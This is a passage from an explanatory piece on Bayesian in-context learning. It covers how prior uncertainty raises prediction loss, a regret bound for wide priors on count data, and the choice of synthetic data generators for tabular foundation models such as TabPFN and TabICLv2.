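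*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* directly tests how much worse a network predicts when it doesn't know which prior applies. One of its networks trained on the full range of μ but received no earlier datasets, so it had to predict from the average of all those priors. On the linear problem, not knowing μ raises an exact predictor's loss by about 3.5 bits per dataset on average, mostly in the first few examples. In a version with yes-or-no outcomes, the network without earlier datasets predicted clearly worse than the one with them after five target examples, but had caught up by 20.

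In some problems, using a crude, wide prior works almost as well as any method that doesn't know the true prior. *Universal priors* considers n counts, such as the number of accidents at each of n junctions, each with its own hidden rate. During training, every set of rates comes from a random prior that allows only a few values. Real rates may vary continuously, which these priors don't allow, but counts are noisy, so a few well-placed rates can produce almost the same distribution of counts as a continuous range.

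The exact estimator for this training distribution uses all n counts to infer the prior, then uses that prior to estimate each rate. Its average squared error exceeds that of an estimator told the true prior by at most a constant times

(log n)³ / (n (log log n)²).

This guarantee holds for every prior whose rates stay below a known maximum, including a narrow one, and is within a factor of log n of the best possible worst-case guarantee. The extra error from using the wide prior therefore shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. The guarantee applies to a trained network only if the network is close to the exact estimator. The paper proves that enough training data will make it close, but the amount the proof requires grows faster than any power of n.

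For real tables, there is no such guarantee, and developers have to guess which extra tasks will help. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single synthetic generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and that TabICLv2 and recent versions of TabPFN have moved towards more diverse priors for this reason. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the work on Mitra found that the generators in a mixture should also be distinct from one another. But adding a generator leaves less training for the others, and a network of fixed size may then approximate all of them less accurately. The exact-predictor losses above don't include this error, which developers can measure only by retraining the network.
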